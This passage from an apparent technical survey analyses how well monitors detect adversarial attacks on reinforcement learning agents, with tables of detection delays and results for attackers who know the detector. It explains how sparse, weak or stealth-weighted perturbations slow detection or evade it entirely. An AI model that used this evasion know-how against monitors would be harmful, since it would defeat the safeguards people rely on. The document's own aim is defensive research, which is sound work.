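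The defence was tested on ten agents, each under four attacks, controlling five kinds of simulated robot. It increased the reward in all 40 cases, but by widely varying amounts. For one humanoid robot under attack, the reward rose from 585 to 5,130, about 94% of what it earned in clean runs with the defence. For a four-legged robot, it rose from −157 to 1,042, only 19% of its clean reward. When the attacker also targeted the detector and the denoiser, the reward fell by up to a further 28%, but in many cases it rose, because fooling the agent and the detector at once is harder than fooling the agent alone.

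In clean runs, the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their original reward. The detectors were at least 95% accurate on clean observations, so they raised false alarms on at most 5% of steps. If every alarm suspended the agent, a 5% false alarm rate would stop a clean run after about 20 steps on average. Denoising a clean observation barely changes it, so a defender who denoises can tolerate far more false alarms than one who suspends the agent.

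These results don't carry over directly to universal perturbations in Atari games. Xiong and colleagues' attackers computed a new perturbation each time and attacked only when the agent was vulnerable, and the observations were lists of 11 to 376 numbers rather than images. Their detector also monitors observations instead of actions. An action monitor could still turn on a denoiser for the rest of the episode after an alarm. Until then, the agent would have to play without the denoiser, which for AD³ in Pong means at least the first 39 seconds.

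## Perturbations that are rare, weak or made with the detector in mind

AD³ assumes that the attacker perturbs the agent's observations throughout the episode. Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the detector could perturb fewer steps and be harder to catch, but say the attack would then be less effective. They measured neither effect. Rarer perturbations do take longer to detect, because evidence of them accumulates more slowly, but whether they do less damage depends on the task.

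### How the delay grows when fewer steps are perturbed

The two-action agent switches actions on 10% of clean steps and 40% of attacked ones. If the attacker perturbs only a tenth of the steps, scattered at random, the overall switching rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. The KL divergence from clean play falls from 0.311 nats per step, when every step is attacked, to 0.0046. Attacking a tenth as many steps therefore reduces the monitor's evidence per step by a factor of about 70, because the divergence shrinks roughly with the square of the change in switching rate when that change is small.

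The approximation ln γ / D for CUSUM's delay, where γ is the average run length to false alarm and D the divergence, fails for an attack this weak. For a run length of 1,000 steps it gives a delay of 1,500, which cannot be right because the monitor raises an alarm every 1,000 steps on average even without an attack. The exact formulas for a continuous signal give about 250 steps. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) uses these formulas to show that the approximation fails when an attacker makes the change weaker as the run length increases. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), by the same authors, extends the analysis to separate observations and proves for two common kinds of data that the same formulas become exact as the attack gets weaker.

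The next table applies the formulas to the two-action agent, for a CUSUM with a run length of 1,000 and weights that match each attack.

| Share of steps perturbed | Switching rate | Divergence per step | Average delay (steps) | Perturbed steps before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 40% | 0.311 | 15 | 15 |
| half | 25% | 0.092 | 39 | 19 |
| a quarter | 17.5% | 0.026 | 94 | 23 |
| a tenth | 13% | 0.0046 | 250 | 25 |
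| a hundredth | 10.3% | 0.00005 | 820 | 8 |

In the last column, the monitor raises the alarm after at most about 25 perturbations, however far apart the attacker spaces them. If every perturbed step does about the same harm, this limits the total damage even when detection is slow.

That limit weakens when the defender wants fewer false alarms. Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the strength of the attack multiplied by the delay, and show that the maximum damage grows with the square root of the run length. For the two-action agent, raising the run length from 1,000 to 100,000 steps raises the worst case from 25 perturbed steps to about 240, while the delay for an attack on every step only doubles, from 15 to 30. A low false alarm rate therefore adds little delay in detecting strong attacks but allows weak ones to do much more damage. To reach the worst case, an attacker must know the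 run length and be able to adjust the attack's strength to it.

A short episode may end before the monitor detects a weak attack. A false alarm rate of 1% per 500-step episode corresponds to about one false alarm every 50,000 steps. At that rate, the monitor needs 28 steps on average to detect an attack on every step, but about 970 to detect an attack on a tenth of the steps, which is almost twice the length of the episode. Similarly, with six actions, the expected noise in the score from AD³'s running table takes about 3,300 steps to fall to 0.0046, or more than three and a half minutes of Pong.

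### Choosing the smallest change worth detecting

These delays are the best case, because the defender rarely knows how often the attacker will perturb the agent. A sum with weights chosen for a switching rate of 40% rises steadily only if the true rate is above about 23%. At 13% it keeps falling back to zero, and any alarm is due to chance.

Some wrong choices delay detection much more than others. The next table compares monitors with an average run length of about 148,000 steps. The first uses the whole-number weights from earlier (a switch adds 3, a repeat subtracts 1, and the threshold is 20), and its delays are calculated exactly, step by step. The other delays are approximations.

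| Weights chosen for a switching rate of | Delay when every step is perturbed | Delay when a tenth are perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31 | 16,000 |
| 13% | 75 | 1,200 |
| both, as two separate sums | 33 | 1,350 |

A monitor tuned to the strong attack needs 18 minutes of Pong to detect the weak one. A monitor tuned to the weak attack takes five seconds instead of two to detect the strong one, a difference that matters little in most games. Running both sums slows detection even less. Each threshold has to rise a little to keep the total number of false alarms the same, which adds two steps to one delay and about 150 to the other.

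The defender still has to decide how weak an attack the weights should be chosen to detect, because for any choice there is a weaker attack that the monitor will practically never detect. Setting the slack in Kazari and colleagues' CUSUM involves the same decision. A sensible starting point is the number of wrong actions an agent can take in an episode without serious loss. If that number is fifty, the defender can ignore an attack that causes five. If two wrong actions could be disastrous, no choice of weights will help much. For example, with the whole-number weights and a threshold of 20, the sum needs at least seven switches to reach an alarm.

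### Tests against attackers who know the detector

Attacks designed to evade the detector test it harder than attacks designed without regard to it. In their 2023 paper, Kazari and colleagues gave the attacker the observers' predictions and alarm thresholds. They trained it to lower the team's reward while keeping the victim's normality scores high, and varied how much weight it put on stealth. They reasoned that a detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge should also withstand one that knows less.

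They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if the victim's average score is never expected to fall below any observer's threshold. They also proved that an easier version of the attacker's problem gives an upper limit on the harm any such attack can do. A defender could in principle compute this limit before deployment and decide whether that much harm is acceptable. But computing it requires training to search for the best attack, and if the search stops too early, the detector will look safer than it is.

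Attackers usually had to give up some impact to gain stealth. In the StarCraft battle of ten units against ten, the detector still caught an informed attack within an average of ten steps when the attack put little weight on stealth, with a false alarm rate close to zero. Attacks that put more weight on stealth were harder to catch, but the victim behaved more normally and the team did better.

Level-Based Foraging, the food-collecting task, was the exception. One informed attack did as much damage as the attack that ignored the detector, but the observers detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that either the agents' observations have too little in common for good predictions or the task needs very precise cooperation. They did not test which explanation applies. The difference matters to a defender because better sensors or a central monitor could improve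 poor predictions, but even a better predictor may have little to detect if a tiny change in behaviour is enough to ruin the task.

In Kazari and colleagues' 2025 paper, the informed attacker tried to keep the victim's normality scores close to their clean average. The table shows the team's average reward before the slash and the Gaussian detector's AUC after it. The two informed attacks weight stealth differently.

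| Task | Reward without attack | Action attack, detector ignored | First informed attack | Second informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiwalker | −12.7 | −107.6 / 0.996 | −96.9 / 0.929 | −89.6 / 0.954 |
| Tag | 101.8 | 64.9 / 0.993 | 65.1 / 0.988 | 69.2 / 0.968 |
| World Comm | 37.6 | 26.7 / 0.995 | 27.8 / 0.992 | 30.1 / 0.912 |
| Pistonball | 228.6 | 83.1 / 0.999 | 95.5 / 0.907 | 139.3 / 0.876 |

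The detector remained effective, with an AUC of at least 0.876 throughout. In Pistonball, the attacker gave up 39% of the damage to lower the AUC to that level. The attacker gave up less in Multiwalker, where the first informed attack lowered the AUC to 0.929 and kept 89% of the damage. An AUC gives little indication of how many of these attacks the detector would catch at a false alarm rate of 1%.

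These attackers appear to have been far from the worst possible. In Multiwalker, the second informed attack did less damage than the first and was also easier to detect, so its training had not found the best compromise between damage and detectability. The World Comm results are more worrying. The random attack, with an AUC of only 0.677, lowered the reward to 30.4, almost as far as the second informed attack did. An informed attacker could have copied the random one and been much harder to detect for nearly the same damage. The informed attacks therefore show what one training method achieved, and they don't guarantee that the detector would catch a better attacker.

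### What no monitor can detect

No monitor can detect an attack that leaves the distribution of everything it observes unchanged. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) describes observation attacks designed to be undetectable in this sense, however large the perturbations are. In the two-action example, swapping up and down is undetectable to a monitor that counts action pairs, provided that the agent's later behaviour stays the same. A monitor that also observes the ball would detect the swap, so whether an attack can be detected depends on what the defender measures.

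The most detailed recent bounds are in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Rani and Franceschetti, 2026), which considers a stronger attacker who sits between an agent and the system it controls. The attacker first eavesdrops to learn how the system responds to actions, then uses that knowledge to feed the agent invented observations and steers the real system towards a catastrophe. The agent is "model-free", meaning it has learned how valuable each action is in each state but has no model of what happens next.

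Their detector checks whether those learned values stay consistent with what the agent experiences. Let $\hat Q(s,a)$ be the agent's estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\hat V(s')$ its estimate of the value of the next state $s'$, and $r$ the reward it receives. The discount factor $g$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts. At each step, the detector computes

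$$d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-g\,\hat V(s')$$

and averages the results separately for each combination of state and action. If the agent's values were perfect, every average would settle at zero in clean play. If they are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, every average settles within $(1+g)\epsilon$ of zero.

Under attack, the averages shift because the attacker's invented observations follow a slightly wrong model. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest such shift over all combinations of state and action. The averages then settle at least $\Phi-(1+g)\epsilon$ away from zero. The detector can separate the two cases if that exceeds the clean limit, which requires

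$$\Phi>2(1+g)\,\epsilon .$$

Rani and Franceschetti call this the information advantage condition, because the agent must have more accurate information about its surroundings than the attacker does. If the attacker interferes only a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the shift shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes $\nu\Phi>2(1+g)\epsilon$. When the attacker is active a tenth of the time, the agent's errors must be a tenth as large. This requires about a hundred times as much training data, since the errors shrink with the inverse square root of the amount of data.

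The attacker's model also improves with the square root of the data, so the agent's training time has to grow in proportion to the time the attacker has spent eavesdropping. Rani and Franceschetti argue that no detector can do better than this, but their proof relies on a condition they derived for their own detector, so it's unclear whether the limit applies to others. They tested the result on a random walk with eleven positions and three moves, running 1,000 trials for each combination of training times. As predicted, a straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually did not.

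An agent that plays Pong from images is far from meeting the assumptions. The proofs need a limited number of states, a bound on the agent's errors, and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. They guarantee eventual detection but give no estimate of the delay. In theory it therefore makes no difference if the perturbation starts late, but in a real episode the clean steps before it would dilute the averages. The constant of proportionality also matters because it contains the factor $(1+g)^2/(1-g)^3$, which is about 9 at the discount factor of 0.4 used in the experiment and about four million at 0.99, a more usual value for agents that plan far ahead.

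### When an undetected attack does little harm

Kazari and colleagues claim that only low-impact attacks can stay hidden, and a version of this can be proved under strict conditions. Suppose a monitor sees the whole episode, including the return, and makes the best possible use of it. Let δ be the most by which its recall exceeds its false alarm rate at any threshold. Then the attack can change the probability of any outcome by at most δ, and lower the average return by at most δ times the range of possible returns. Returns in Pong range over 42 points, so if δ is 0.1, the attack lowers the average return by at most 4.2 points.

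Real monitors do not meet these conditions. An action monitor does not see the return, which can matter greatly. The foraging attack did so much damage that a monitor tracking the team's reward would eventually have detected it. But *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies attackers who cause safety violations while keeping the loss of reward within a set tolerance, which leaves a reward monitor little to detect.

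Timing is a more basic problem, because the proof allows the monitor to wait until the episode is over. The monitor can raise an alarm in time to prevent harm only if the harm builds up gradually, as in a game that the agent loses through many small errors. In other tasks, a few actions cause most of the harm. Lin and colleagues tested agents in five Atari games, perturbing an agent's observations only when it strongly preferred one action over another. This reduced the agent's reward as much as perturbing every step did, with a quarter as many perturbations. In the two-action example, perturbing a quarter as often gives the monitor about a twelfth as much evidence per step. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), perturbing one to three steps was enough for a successful attack on agents in Atari games.

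These results contradict the remark by Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues that perturbing fewer steps makes an attack less effective, at least when the attacker can choose which steps to perturb. Such an attacker needs more than a fixed pattern. Lin and colleagues computed a new perturbation for every image they attacked, using a method that Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues consider too slow to use during play. The remark is probably right for perturbations at random moments, because they would mostly hit steps where the choice of action hardly matters.

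How much a single action can affect the outcome depends more on the task than on the agent. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, study attackers who replace the agent's actions directly. They argue that limiting the size of a change does not make an attack stealthy, because a small change can still have an obvious effect on what happens next. They also prove an upper limit on the loss from such an attack. The limit is proportional to the most that swapping one action for another can change the next-state probabilities, and it doesn't depend on the agent's policy. They therefore suggest that a robust policy may not always exist, in which case detection may be the better defence.

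The limit is too loose to use as a safety guarantee. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant of proportionality is 19,800, although the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100. The limit is therefore informative only if swapping an action changes those probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. It does suggest making single actions less decisive, a precaution that needs no monitor. For example, capping a robot's speed gives the agent time to correct a wrong move and a monitor time to collect evidence before the damage is done.
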